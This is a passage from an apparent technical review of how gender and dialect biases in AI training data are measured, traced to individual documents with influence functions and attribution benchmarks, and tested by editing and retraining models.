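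The average fall of 8.5 points may be partly due to how the researchers counted. In the corpus they counted gendered words, but in the output they counted whole texts and discarded any with words of both genders. Suppose that 60 per cent of gendered words are male and that each text contains three of them, chosen independently. Then 21.6 per cent of texts are entirely male and 6.4 per cent entirely female. Once the mixed texts are discarded, 77 per cent of the remaining texts are male, although only 60 per cent of the gendered words in the full set were. Real texts usually follow one person, so their gendered words are not independent and the effect would be smaller, but it would still be in the same direction as the reported amplification.

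Some of the job titles are also ambiguous. "Model", "conductor" and "driver" all have meanings unrelated to a person's work, and a search for these words retrieves those uses too.

### What the fine-tuning data can explain

The base model's output broadly matched the corpus, but the output of later versions shifted sharply towards women. Thaler and colleagues looked for the cause in the much smaller datasets used for post-training.

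Male words still outnumbered female words in the worked examples, by 61 per cent to 39 per cent, but the split was more balanced than in Dolma. The published averages imply that women's mean share across the occupations was between about 25 and 34 per cent in Dolma, and therefore between about 36 and 45 per cent in the output of the version trained on the worked examples. A model that simply imitated those examples would end up in the second range, so the count plausibly explains the first step.

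After the second step, preference training, women's mean share rose above one half even though the preference data were also skewed towards men, so the direction of the skew alone cannot explain the rise. The data consist of pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected, and the training makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The imbalance towards men was 12.8 per cent in the accepted answers and 20.4 per cent in the rejected ones, so a model that learns from the contrast could move towards women. Thaler and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it, which would require training on altered pairs.

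How to count a pattern depends on how the data is used in training. For text that a model imitates, the relevant figure is the proportion of the text that contains the pattern. For preference pairs, the difference between how often the pattern appears in preferred and rejected responses matters more, and an audit that combined the two counts would miss it.

Gadhia and colleagues found a larger mismatch in Olmo 3, whose stories contained more women after each stage of post-training. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after the worked examples, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the base model made 30 per cent of the characters in an occupation women, these ratios would raise the share to about 50, 54 and 57 per cent.

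The initial jump is better established than the later growth. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data, run from 1.72 to 3.11 for the first ratio, 1.65 to 4.65 for the second and 2.14 to 4.62 for the third. All three exclude 1, the value that would mean no change from the base model, but they overlap heavily.

Gadhia and colleagues looked for a cause in the roughly 2.1 million worked examples used in the first stage. They counted 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones, a female surplus of 7.7 per cent. If a model chose genders in those proportions, about 52 per cent of its characters would be women, and the odds of a female character would be only 1.08 times those of an even split. A separate program judged the gender of people mentioned in the 15 occupations and found that most of these occupations leaned male. The researchers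 conclude that neither count explains the rise.

This result rules out a simple explanation, that the model copies the gender balance of its examples, but other explanations remain possible. The program that judged occupations read only the users' requests, whereas this kind of training usually teaches a model to produce the answers. A request might mention an engineer without stating a gender and receive an answer about a woman. The audit also did not cover the data for the two later stages. In the last stage, the developers rewarded the model for tasks whose answers a program can check, and it is not obvious what gender count would be relevant to such rewards.

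### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies appear to contradict each other about base models. The base version of OLMo 7B wrote about fewer women than its corpus or the official statistics would suggest, while the base version of Olmo 3 wrote about more women than the official statistics would suggest for nearly all the occupations tested. Post-training increased women's share in both models.

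The findings conflict partly because the studies used different standards. Thaler and colleagues measured amplification against the training corpus, while Gadhia and colleagues measured the skew against the workforce. If women made up 20 per cent of an occupation in the corpus, 30 per cent in the workforce and 25 per cent in the output, the model would over-represent them compared with the corpus but under-represent them compared with the workforce. However, Thaler and colleagues' base model under-represented women by both standards on average, so the choice of standard does not fully explain the conflict.

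The prompts are a more likely cause. Thaler and colleagues gave the base model short openings that did not call for a gender. Gadhia and colleagues asked for a personal story and told the model to fill in missing details, such as name, gender and ethnicity. That instruction might lead a model to invent specific, varied characters, even if it would continue an ordinary sentence with "he".

The studies also detected gender differently. Thaler and colleagues looked for gendered words, so they did not count a text that named its subject Maria but used no pronouns. Gadhia and colleagues used another language model, which could take names into account. In a test on stories written to a stated gender, it identified that gender 90.5 per cent of the time. Almost 16 per cent of those stories were in the first person with no gendered pronouns, so a pronoun count would have missed them. If the models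 tended to indicate women's gender by name and men's by pronoun, the two methods would give different results for the same stories.

Finally, the models were trained on different data, although they share a developer and a name. OLMo 7B was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens of Dolma, and Olmo 3 on a newer and larger collection. Gadhia and colleagues audited only the fine-tuning data, so there is no matching count to show whether women were more common in the text used to train the newer base model. They chose their 15 occupations partly because the base model treated some mostly male jobs as held by women. But the same skew appeared in nearly all of the 84 occupations they had considered, so the choice of occupations explains little.

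Running each study's prompts on the other's model would separate the effect of the prompts from that of the training data, but neither group did this. Thaler and colleagues expect biases like Dolma's in closed corpora too, which is reasonable for text drawn from the same web. But the contrast with Olmo 3 is a reason not to assume that a closed model's output leans the same way as OLMo 7B's.

### Comparing like with like

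A researcher who counts the wrong part of the data can get the wrong answer about amplification, even if the count is accurate. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) showed this with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early version of the openly available image generator, which was trained on pictures and captions from LAION.

The researchers used WIMBD to find captions that named each of 62 occupations and randomly selected 500 pictures for each. They then generated 500 pictures per occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". A program classified the people in both sets as men or women, and they kept only the pictures it classified with at least 90 per cent confidence.

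Let T be the percentage of women in the training pictures and G the percentage in the generated ones. Amplification is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

This measures how much further the output is from an even split than the data are. It treats a skew towards men the same as a skew towards women, so it can give a different result from the measure Thaler and colleagues used, as these invented cases show.

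| Women in the data | Women in the output | Output minus data | Amplification, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | −10 | +10 |
| 70% | 60% | −10 | −10 |
| 70% | 80% | +10 | +10 |

Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations in which the majority gender differed between the training pictures and the output. For example, if most hair stylists were women in the training pictures but men in the output, the occupation would not count towards the average. Such reversals can be among a model's largest errors, but they do not strengthen an existing skew.

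For engineers, the model seemed to amplify the skew considerably. Women made up 25 per cent of the engineers in the training pictures and 10 per cent in the output, which gives A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. But some captions stated the person's gender, and the prompts never did. Women made up 40 per cent of the engineers when the caption stated a gender and 10 per cent when it did not. The captions in the second group are more like the prompts, and amplification relative to that group was zero.

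The difference arises because caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68 per cent of the female mechanics but only 30 per cent of the male ones. At those rates, in a collection of 1,000 pictures of mechanics, 800 of men and 200 of women, the captions would omit the gender of 560 men and 64 women. Women would make up 20 per cent of all the pictures but about 10 per cent of those captioned "mechanic" with no gender given. A model that learned this second proportion exactly would appear to have halved the share of women.

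Captions and prompts also differed in meaning. In the training data, "president" often meant the head of a company or a club, but when prompted with the word, the model produced pictures of what looked like heads of state. The researchers therefore used a program that measures sentence similarity to select, for each occupation, the 500 captions most like each prompt. The gap shrank with each correction.

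| Training pictures used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions that do not state a gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions that do not state a gender | 4.35 points |

Comparing like with like thus removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The amount left depended on the prompt. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" a worker, too small to distinguish from zero, but 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" a worker. The corrections may have missed some difference between the captions and the second prompt, or the model may really amplify the skew when asked for a portrait.

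In a further test, the researchers used the training captions themselves as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This average is misleadingly low because many of the captions stated a gender, which the model drew correctly 98 per cent of the time. For captions that did not state a gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small.

These results change the explanation for the skew, but someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only one time in ten. The cause is mostly a habit among caption writers, who left men's gender unstated because they took it for granted. That makes the skew a systemic pattern in how people portray workers, which the model reproduced fairly faithfully. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that rewriting captions to resemble real prompts might reduce the gap, though a developer would have to retrain the model to find out.

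The same problem could affect the study of OLMo 7B. Thaler and colleagues could count only sentences with a gendered word, while their prompts had none. If writers specify "female plumber" but rarely "male plumber", women will be more common in the sentences they could count than in the text that best resembles the prompts. This mismatch could then explain part of the 8.5-point fall. Thaler and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with matched text, so the size of the effect is unknown.

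### Who wrote the labels

The models in the examples so far learned from text or pictures as people had published them. Other models learn from labels that someone adds afterwards, so an audit has to cover the labelling too. A common example is moderation systems, which companies train on posts that paid workers, known as annotators, have marked as toxic or acceptable.

In several widely used datasets of tweets labeled for offensiveness, annotators were more likely to mark a tweet as offensive if it had features of African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. Models trained on these datasets learned the association and were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were in the dialect or came from users who identified themselves as African American.

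Counting alone does not show whether the labels are wrong. The tweets in the dialect could have contained more abuse, or the annotators could have misread harmless phrases. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by keeping the tweets the same and changing what the annotators know. When researchers drew annotators' attention to a tweet's dialect and its author's likely race, the annotators became significantly less likely to call tweets in the dialect offensive. Since the words were the same, part of the original association must have come from how annotators interpreted them.

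Annotators' own views also affect the labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that annotators who were more conservative or scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on their labels can therefore remove harmless posts by Black users and leave up posts that attack them. A dataset's majority label may also depend on which views happened to be most common among its annotators.

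More labels from the same annotators would not help, as with the prejudiced ratings in Suresh and Guttag's example. An auditor needs to know who labelled each example, and ideally to have labels from several people. The auditor can't do this check if the dataset stores only one final label per tweet.

Replacing the annotators with AI does not solve the problem. For *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, researchers used language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, to label seven hate-speech datasets, then trained classifiers on the labels. The classifiers flagged tweets in African American English more often than tweets in standard American English, and more of those flags were false alarms. Mentioning the dialect in the prompt made the language models more likely to label these tweets hateful or offensive, although the same step had made human annotators more lenient.

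### The legal duty to examine data

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this work compulsory. Article 10 covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many tools for recruitment, education and credit scoring. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must have suitable practices for documenting and managing where their data came from, how they were labelled, and what they are supposed to measure and represent. Under the last requirement, the developer in the invented hiring example would have to acknowledge using past hiring decisions as a stand-in for job performance.

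Developers must also examine the data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any they find. Under the article, this duty applies especially to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, such as a policing tool that sends officers to places where they then record more arrests. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system, so American data may be inadequate for a system meant for Romania.

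Article 10 does not specify a measure of bias or a reference population. A developer could compare a recruitment dataset with the workforce, with qualified applicants or with an even split, and reach a different conclusion depending on the comparison. Article 10 also does not require developers to publish the data, so outside researchers may be unable to repeat a developer's examination.

The duty has not yet taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

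The same regulation addresses an obstacle to auditing. Developers cannot check whether a dataset treats ethnic groups differently without knowing people's ethnicity, and European privacy law normally restricts the use of that information. A new Article 4a lets developers process such sensitive data if doing so is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

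## Tracing a model's behaviour to individual training documents

Counting can show that a corpus pairs "nurse" with "she", but not which documents a model learned the association from. Researchers look for those documents with training data attribution, which estimates how a model's behaviour would differ if a given document had been left out of training. The direct test is to remove the document, train the model again and compare the two models. Doing this for each of a million documents would take a million training runs, so most methods estimate the result from one trained model.

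### The influence-function estimate

The best-known estimate, the influence function, dates from the statistics of the 1970s. Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Suppose that a model learned from n documents. Let L(z) be its loss on a document z, and let f be the behaviour of interest, such as the probability that it continues "the nurse said that" with "she". The estimate needs three more quantities:

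- ∇L(z), the gradient of the loss, lists how fast the loss on z rises as each weight increases.
- ∇f lists how fast the behaviour changes as each weight increases.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of curvatures. It gives the rate at which the gradient of the average loss changes as the weights move.

At the end of training, the weights are at the lowest point of the average loss, where its gradient is zero. Each document contributes (1/n)·∇L(z) to that gradient, and the contributions cancel out. Removing z leaves a gradient of −(1/n)·∇L(z), so the weights have to move until the gradient is zero again. A small move Δ changes the gradient by about H·Δ, so Δ has to satisfy H·Δ = (1/n)·∇L(z). This gives

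Δ = (1/n)·H⁻¹·∇L(z),

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H and undoes multiplication by it. Multiplying by ∇f turns the change in the weights into a change in behaviour:

change in f ≈ (1/n)·∇f·H⁻¹·∇L(z).

A negative result means the document supports the behaviour, since removing it would weaken the behaviour. The result is large when training on the document changes weights that matter to f and that the other documents constrain only weakly.

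The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 provides a simple check of the formula. The model is a single number θ, and its loss on a data point x is ½(x − θ)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4. The gradient for a point is θ − x, which is −6 for the point 10. H is 1, and ∇f is also 1 because the behaviour of interest is θ itself. The formula predicts that removing 10 will change the mean by (1/5) × (−6) = −1.2. The actual change is −1.5, from 4 to 2.5.

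The error arises because the formula uses the curvature of all five points, but only four remain. Dividing −1.2 by 4/5 gives exactly −1.5. With 1,000 points, the same error would be about 0.1 per cent.

Removing several points at once makes the error larger. Removing 4 on its own doesn't change the mean, and the formula correctly predicts zero. Its prediction for removing 4 and 10 together is therefore still −1.2, but the mean actually falls by 2, to 2.

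### Why the estimate is less reliable for large networks

The loss in the example is shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point. A neural network's loss usually has flat and downward-curving directions too, and developers rarely train until the loss stops falling. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that this breaks the assumptions behind the formula, and H may have no usable inverse. Researchers usually address this with damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, but damping also changes the prediction. In the five-number example, a damping of 1 would double H and halve the prediction to −0.6.

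In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore interpret influence in a neural network as the trained model's response to giving a document more weight, rather than as a prediction of what retraining would do.

H is also far too large to compute. Dai and colleagues used a small language model with about 67 million weights, for which H would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries. Practical methods approximate H, for example by ignoring interactions between different layers of the network.

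Two problems would remain even if one document's effect could be calculated perfectly. The effect can be smaller than the difference between models trained with different random seeds. Documents can also be redundant, so removing one of a thousand copies of a text changes almost nothing, even if the copies together taught the model a stereotype.

One strength of the formula is that f can be almost any score. Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2022), in *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*, proved that f need not be the training loss, so it can be the result of a bias test. They checked the method on artificial data with three clusters by leaving out each point in turn and retraining. The estimates had a correlation above 0.8 with the real effects for every point in one cluster, but for only 52 and 44 per cent of the points in the other two, so they can be poor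 even for a small problem.

### Gender bias traced to newspaper articles

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) ran the most thorough test on a social bias. They trained GloVe word vectors on two collections of articles and measured gender bias with a word-association test, which compares how close science words and arts words are to male and female words. They defined a document's contribution as the bias of vectors trained on the full corpus minus the bias of vectors trained without that document. For comparison, they also tested a harmless association, between musical instruments or weapons and pleasant or unpleasant words.

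GloVe has so many parameters that H for the newspaper vectors would have had about 86 million rows. The researchers simplified the problem by holding everything fixed except each word's own vector. H then splits into a separate 200-row table for each word, and they only needed to calculate the tables for words in the bias test. This made it possible to estimate every article's contribution.

Random variation made it infeasible to check the estimates for single articles. Among newspaper vectors that differed only in their seed, the standard deviation of the gender effect was about 11 per cent of its average, while the largest estimated contribution of any article was about half of one per cent. The researchers therefore removed sets of articles with the most extreme estimates, trained five new versions without each set, and compared the average result with the prediction.

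| | Simple English Wikipedia | *New York Times*, 1987–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 29,344 | 1,412,846 |
| Words | 17 million | 976 million |
| Gender effect with all articles | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| Articles removed at a time | 10 to 1,000 | 100 to 10,000 |
| Agreement on gender (r²) | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| Agreement on instruments and weapons (r²) | 0.993 | 0.997 |

Removing a chosen set changed the bias score significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for random sets, which is about as many as false alarms alone would produce. Removing 1,000 *Times* articles, or 0.07 per cent of the total, reversed the gender effect. When a removal reversed the bias, the method still ranked the sets correctly but underestimated the change, so the high r² does not mean that the predicted amounts were right.

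The method also found influential documents that counting word co-occurrences missed. Removing the ten Wikipedia articles with the largest estimated contributions cut the gender effect by 40 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the ten chosen by co-occurrence. Some of the most influential *Times* articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related ones.

A reader could see why most of the 50 most influential *Times* articles affected the association between men and science. Those that increased it included obituaries of male astronomers and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all men. Those that reduced it included interviews with women scientists and an article on the obstacles facing women in astronomy.

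Astronomy is prominent partly because of the words chosen for the test. "Astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists, and a few documents can move a rare word's vector a long way. Some of these articles may therefore have changed the test score a lot without much changing how the vectors represent gender in general.

McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, used the same estimates to give biased documents less weight instead of deleting them. On Simple English Wikipedia, this reduced the gender effect from 0.577 to 0.461, but each adjustment works for only one bias test. McGovern's description of the corpus matches that of Brunet and colleagues, but her score for instruments and weapons before any adjustment was 1.04, while theirs was 0.108. That gap is several times the variation Brunet and colleagues found between seeds, and neither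 paper explains it.

### Faster methods and ways to score them

Language models are too large for the GloVe shortcut, so researchers have developed several families of methods that need less computation. One of these, gradient similarity, leaves out H and compares the gradient of a training document with the gradient of the model's output. The document gets a high score if both would push the weights in a similar direction. Some versions multiply the gradients. Others use the cosine of the angle between them, which stops a few very large gradients from dominating the scores.

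Random-projection methods compress each gradient from millions of numbers into a few thousand random combinations of them, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. TrackStar compresses gradients this way and then approximately corrects for curvature. LESS also compresses them, but adjusts them for how the training algorithm scales its steps. K-FAC and its extension EK-FAC keep more of H by approximating the curvature within each layer.

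Near-exact methods, such as MAGIC and SOURCE, follow a document's effect through the steps of the training run. They should match real retraining more closely, but Sindlinger and colleagues excluded these methods from their tests because they are hard to apply to many outputs at once.

Text retrieval is the simplest approach and does not estimate cause and effect. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the output and gives more weight to rare words. Other methods compare numerical representations of the texts' meaning.

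The best way to test any of these methods is to remove the documents it ranks highest, retrain the model, and see how much the behaviour changes. In a broader version of this test, researchers train models on hundreds of random subsets of the data and check whether the method's scores predict how those models differ. Both tests take a lot of compute, so many researchers instead plant known examples in the training data and check whether the method finds them.

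### Finding toxic and biased examples

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared many of these methods in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark with three tasks. In the toxicity and bias task, they mixed 66 to 97 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations and trained models on the mixture. One unsafe example gave advice on persuading people that the Rwandan genocide never happened. Each method then ranked the training examples by their influence on a separate set of unsafe answers.

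A ranking scores 1 if it puts every unsafe example ahead of all the others, and a random ranking would score less than 0.01. In a harder version, the researchers added between 66 and 121 examples in which the assistant refuses an offensive request. These are the results for a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with about one billion parameters, averaged over three sets of unsafe examples.

| Method | Harmless conversations only | Refusals added |
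|---|---|---|
| Wildguard, a classifier for unsafe text | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Similarity of the model's internal representations | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Gradient similarity, by angle | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| EK-FAC influence function | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| Gradient similarity, by multiplication | 0.550 | 0.302 |

The two simple baselines at the top did best. The refusals barely affected the classifier but caused errors in all the other methods, which tended to flag text on the same subject even when its message was the opposite. An auditor looking for the source of a prejudice could likewise blame articles that criticise it.

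A method that is better at spotting unsafe text can be worse at finding the text that made a model unsafe. The researchers also removed the 30 examples that each of four methods ranked highest, without the added refusals, and retrained the models. Removing LESS's choices produced the lowest rate of seriously unsafe answers for all three models on all three sets, even though Wildguard was better on average at spotting unsafe examples. On one set, the largest model gave such answers 22.7 per cent of the time after LESS's choices were removed, compared with 27.3 per cent for Wildguard's and 40.7 per cent with nothing removed.

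Some of these differences may be chance. A model trained on no unsafe examples gave seriously unsafe answers 32 per cent of the time on that set, which is worse than with either filter. Either the filters removed harmless-looking examples that also encouraged unsafe answers, or training runs vary by several points.

The benchmark's tests on facts show a similar gap between relevance and influence. On an older set of questions, BM25 ranked 87 per cent of the supporting texts in its top 50 for the largest model, compared with 4 per cent for LESS. But when the researchers removed ten texts chosen by each method and retrained the model, it got 29 per cent of the facts right without the texts LESS chose and 39 per cent without those BM25 chose. LESS was therefore better at finding texts the model depended on, even though BM25 was better at finding texts that stated a fact.

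Jiao and colleagues also used the methods to choose training data. In one comparison, data chosen by a classifier that rates educational value led to an average score of 50.6 per cent on seven tests, compared with 50.3 per cent for gradient similarity and 49.8 per cent for random choice. Gradient similarity needed about ten times as much computing as the classifier. No method was best on every task.

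### Influence from indirect evidence

Two studies from late 2026 found that much of a model's behaviour depends on documents that do not contain the pattern being studied. Dai and colleagues examined 15 grammatical patterns in small models trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that directly used it, identified the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences (about 2.5 per cent of the corpus), and retrained without those 60,000.

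Removing this indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing similar random sentences did, for every pattern in all five models. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. For the five patterns common enough to allow the comparison, removing the indirect evidence also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences that used the pattern directly.

Sindlinger and colleagues found something similar for facts such as Paris being the capital of France. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one. The first model got roughly 660 of the facts that the corpus supported well right, and the second got only 261 of these wrong.

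They then used K-FAC to find the ten most influential sentences for each of those 261 facts. Only 19 per cent of these sentences mentioned both names, while 66 per cent mentioned just one. Some were fragments, such as a place and a date at the start of a news report. These probably scored highly because the method adjusts for gradient size, which favours very short texts.

Neither study examined prejudice, but a stereotype could build up in the same way. A model might learn to link a group with crime partly from texts that never state the link, such as crime reports that name the neighbourhoods where the group lives but not the group itself. Deleting the openly prejudiced documents could leave much of the association in place.

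### Training on the output

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual calculation by estimating how training on the model's output would change the model's loss on each document. This might work because, if f is the loss on the output, swapping the output and the document leaves the influence formula, ∇f·H⁻¹·∇L(z), unchanged.

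DABGO makes two copies of the model. It trains one copy for ten steps to make the output being traced more likely, and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. In both copies, it limits changes to weights that matter for the rest of the data. It then measures the loss on every training document in both copies, and gives the highest scores to the documents whose loss differs most between them.

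The researchers tested DABGO on two small models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and one on old books. They gave each model one extra training step on the documents that a method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the output changed. The table gives the average change as a percentage of the original probability. Gecko is a text-retrieval program that compares meanings.

| Documents used | Random | TrackStar | BM25 | Gecko | DABGO |
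|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, top 1 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 159.1 | 43.5 | 133.8 |
| Wikipedia, top 20 | 8.9 | 10.3 | 68.3 | 14.5 | 76.7 |
| Books, top 1 | 42.9 | 61.7 | 75.7 | 127.5 | 98.3 |
| Books, top 20 | 42.8 | 60.6 | 104.4 | 258.5 | 470.7 |

For facts, a single document with the right words had the largest effect, and the simple search formula found it. For style, DABGO's advantage appeared only with more documents, which fits the researchers' view that a writing style comes from many passages.

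An extra training step at the end only roughly approximates removing a document from the start. For four outputs, the researchers retrained the model without the highest-ranked documents. Removing the documents DABGO chose lowered the probability of those outputs more than removing those chosen by any other method. This supports DABGO, but four outputs is a very small sample.

Another drawback of DABGO for studying bias is that it scores only the size of a change, not its direction. Brunet and colleagues could separate the obituaries that strengthened the association between men and science from the articles that weakened it, while DABGO would list both together.

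### How far the methods agree

Attribution methods often identify different training documents as the source of the same output. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, representations from separate models, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on five datasets and had each method rank 1,000 documents for each combination.

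Rankings from different families had little in common, and even those within a family usually agreed only moderately. The researchers then tried an easier test, using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only within families. Between families, it passed 65 per cent only when one method used shared words and the other used representations from a separate model.

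The pairwise test is also more lenient than it looks, because the researchers fitted the prediction rule separately for each output. A method that reliably reversed another's order would therefore count as predicting it well. This may partly explain why influence functions and gradient similarity did well on this test although their full rankings were almost unrelated.

The pattern of agreement was much the same across models, so it is not specific to one network. When Schoenegger and Roth read some of the results, they found that word matching often picked up instructions repeated across the training examples, while the other methods more often grouped examples that needed similar kinds of answers. They did not retrain any models to check which rankings were right. An auditor who uses only one family of methods may therefore get a list of documents that another family would not rank highly.

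### Judging the documents that attribution finds

Attribution is most useful for choosing which training documents to read. Suppose a model links a town with crime. If the most influential documents are police reports, an auditor should check whether the police watched that town more closely than other towns. If they are crime novels, the model has learned a literary convention as fact. If they are abusive posts, the developer has a reason to filter that source. Counting how often the town's name appears near "crime" would not separate these cases as easily.

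Yet the kind of document does not determine whether the association is true, so an auditor still has to check it against outside figures. Influence does not measure fairness either. The obituaries in the *Times* were presumably accurate, and they described a profession that had admitted few women. Deleting them would lower the bias score by removing true statements about the past. The article on the obstacles facing women in astronomy was also factual, but it had the opposite effect on the score.

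Attribution is also weak evidence for blaming a single document. One article's effect on the *Times* vectors was too small to distinguish from the variation between random seeds, and a single behaviour in a language model may depend on tens of thousands of texts. An auditor can read a random sample of the highest-ranked documents and estimate how many are reports, fiction or abuse. The estimate is more reliable if another family of methods gives a similar mix, but confirming that the model depended on those documents requires removing them and retraining.

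## Changing the training data and training again

Counts and attribution scores can suggest that a pattern in the training data causes a behaviour. The most direct test is to change the pattern, train the model again with everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour changes. Documents that pair "nurse" with "she" may also differ from other documents in subject, period and style, and a count cannot show which difference matters. If a researcher changes only the pronouns, subject, period and style stay the same in both training runs, so they cannot explain a difference between the two models.

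A full test would repeat every training stage before post-training for each suspected pattern. Those stages took about 47 days for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, so most researchers instead start from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and repeat only a short stretch of training.

### A recipe for editing and retraining

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general procedure and applies it to the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model family that preceded Olmo 3. The procedure requires saved checkpoints and the exact training text in its original order, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

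The researchers first chose test items from a collection of simple facts, such as Athens being the capital of Greece. They selected the facts that the model got wrong at every checkpoint up to a certain point and right from then on. They then searched the text that the model had been trained on just before it learned each fact for documents that contained both names. They replaced these with unrelated documents, nearly always of exactly the same length, and trained the model again from the previous checkpoint. They left the other documents unchanged and in the same order.

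The researchers compared the result with an unedited rerun, because even identical runs differ slightly. This matters because they had chosen items that the original run got right. In a later experiment with exam questions, unedited reruns got only 78 to 90 per cent of the chosen items right. Comparing the edited model with the original would have counted that loss as an effect of the edit too.

They also tested control items, which were all the facts they had not targeted. If an edit had damaged the model generally, accuracy on these would have fallen too. The experiment on simple facts took about 80 short training runs to test one hypothesis, because it covered four stretches of training, each with an unedited version and three edited ones, and the researchers ran every version five times.

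### How much co-occurrence explains

Removing the documents that contained both names lowered both models' accuracy on the chosen facts. But accuracy stayed between 30.7 and 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that kind of fact. Co-occurrence in the latest batch of text was therefore only part of the reason the models learned these facts.

Learning stopped completely when the researchers removed every document that mentioned either name. This affected 17 to 44 per cent of the documents instead of 0.5 to 4.7 per cent, but accuracy on the control items hardly changed. The result fits the finding by Sindlinger and colleagues that most of the influential sentences for a fact mention only one of its two names. Earlier batches of text, which the researchers did not change, may have contributed too.

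Researchers can remove documents to test whether a model needed them, or add documents to test whether they help. When Nadkarni and colleagues moved documents containing both names from the next batch into an earlier one, the model learned more of the facts early. It still missed some, although the original model had learned all of them by the next checkpoint.

Exam questions often have no pair of names to search for, so the researchers used BM25, the standard search formula, to find relevant documents. The table's last column gives the share of the model's advantage over the baseline that disappeared when the researchers removed those documents.

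| Model and question set | Unedited rerun | Documents removed | Baseline | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 89.8% | 76.0% | 26.9% | 22% |
| 1B, science (OpenBookQA) | 88.7% | 70.2% | 27.6% | 30% |
| 1B, science (SciQ) | 89.8% | 48.3% | 25.0% | 64% |
| 7B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 84.8% | 46.8% | 26.9% | 66% |
| 7B, science (OpenBookQA) | 78.0% | 65.3% | 27.6% | 25% |
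| 7B, science (SciQ) | 80.6% | 50.6% | 25.0% | 54% |

A search method based on meaning had a smaller effect in all six cases. The OpenBookQA figures are the least certain because they come from only 47 and 50 questions. Imprecise searching probably explains some of what remained. In samples of the documents that the various methods found, OpenAI's GPT-5 classified between 10 and 61 per cent as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the method and question set.

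### Swapping pronouns

The forerunner of this work is an experiment in *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open models trained on the same text in the same order. For models of four sizes, the researchers repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training, or 7 per cent of the total, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. All four then gave the stereotyped answer less often on WinoBias, a test that links pronouns to jobs. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite. Performance on a general language test fell only slightly.

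That edit changed masculine pronouns throughout the text, so the models may have learned to favour "she" in general as well as losing links between men and particular jobs.

Nadkarni and colleagues made a narrower change. They also used WinoBias, which contains sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The model has to say who "she" is. Based on the sentence's meaning, the answer is the developer, and it would be the same with "he". A model that answers correctly with "he" but not with "she" has relied on a stereotype instead of the meaning, and its answer is wrong even if it has accurate figures on how many developers are men.

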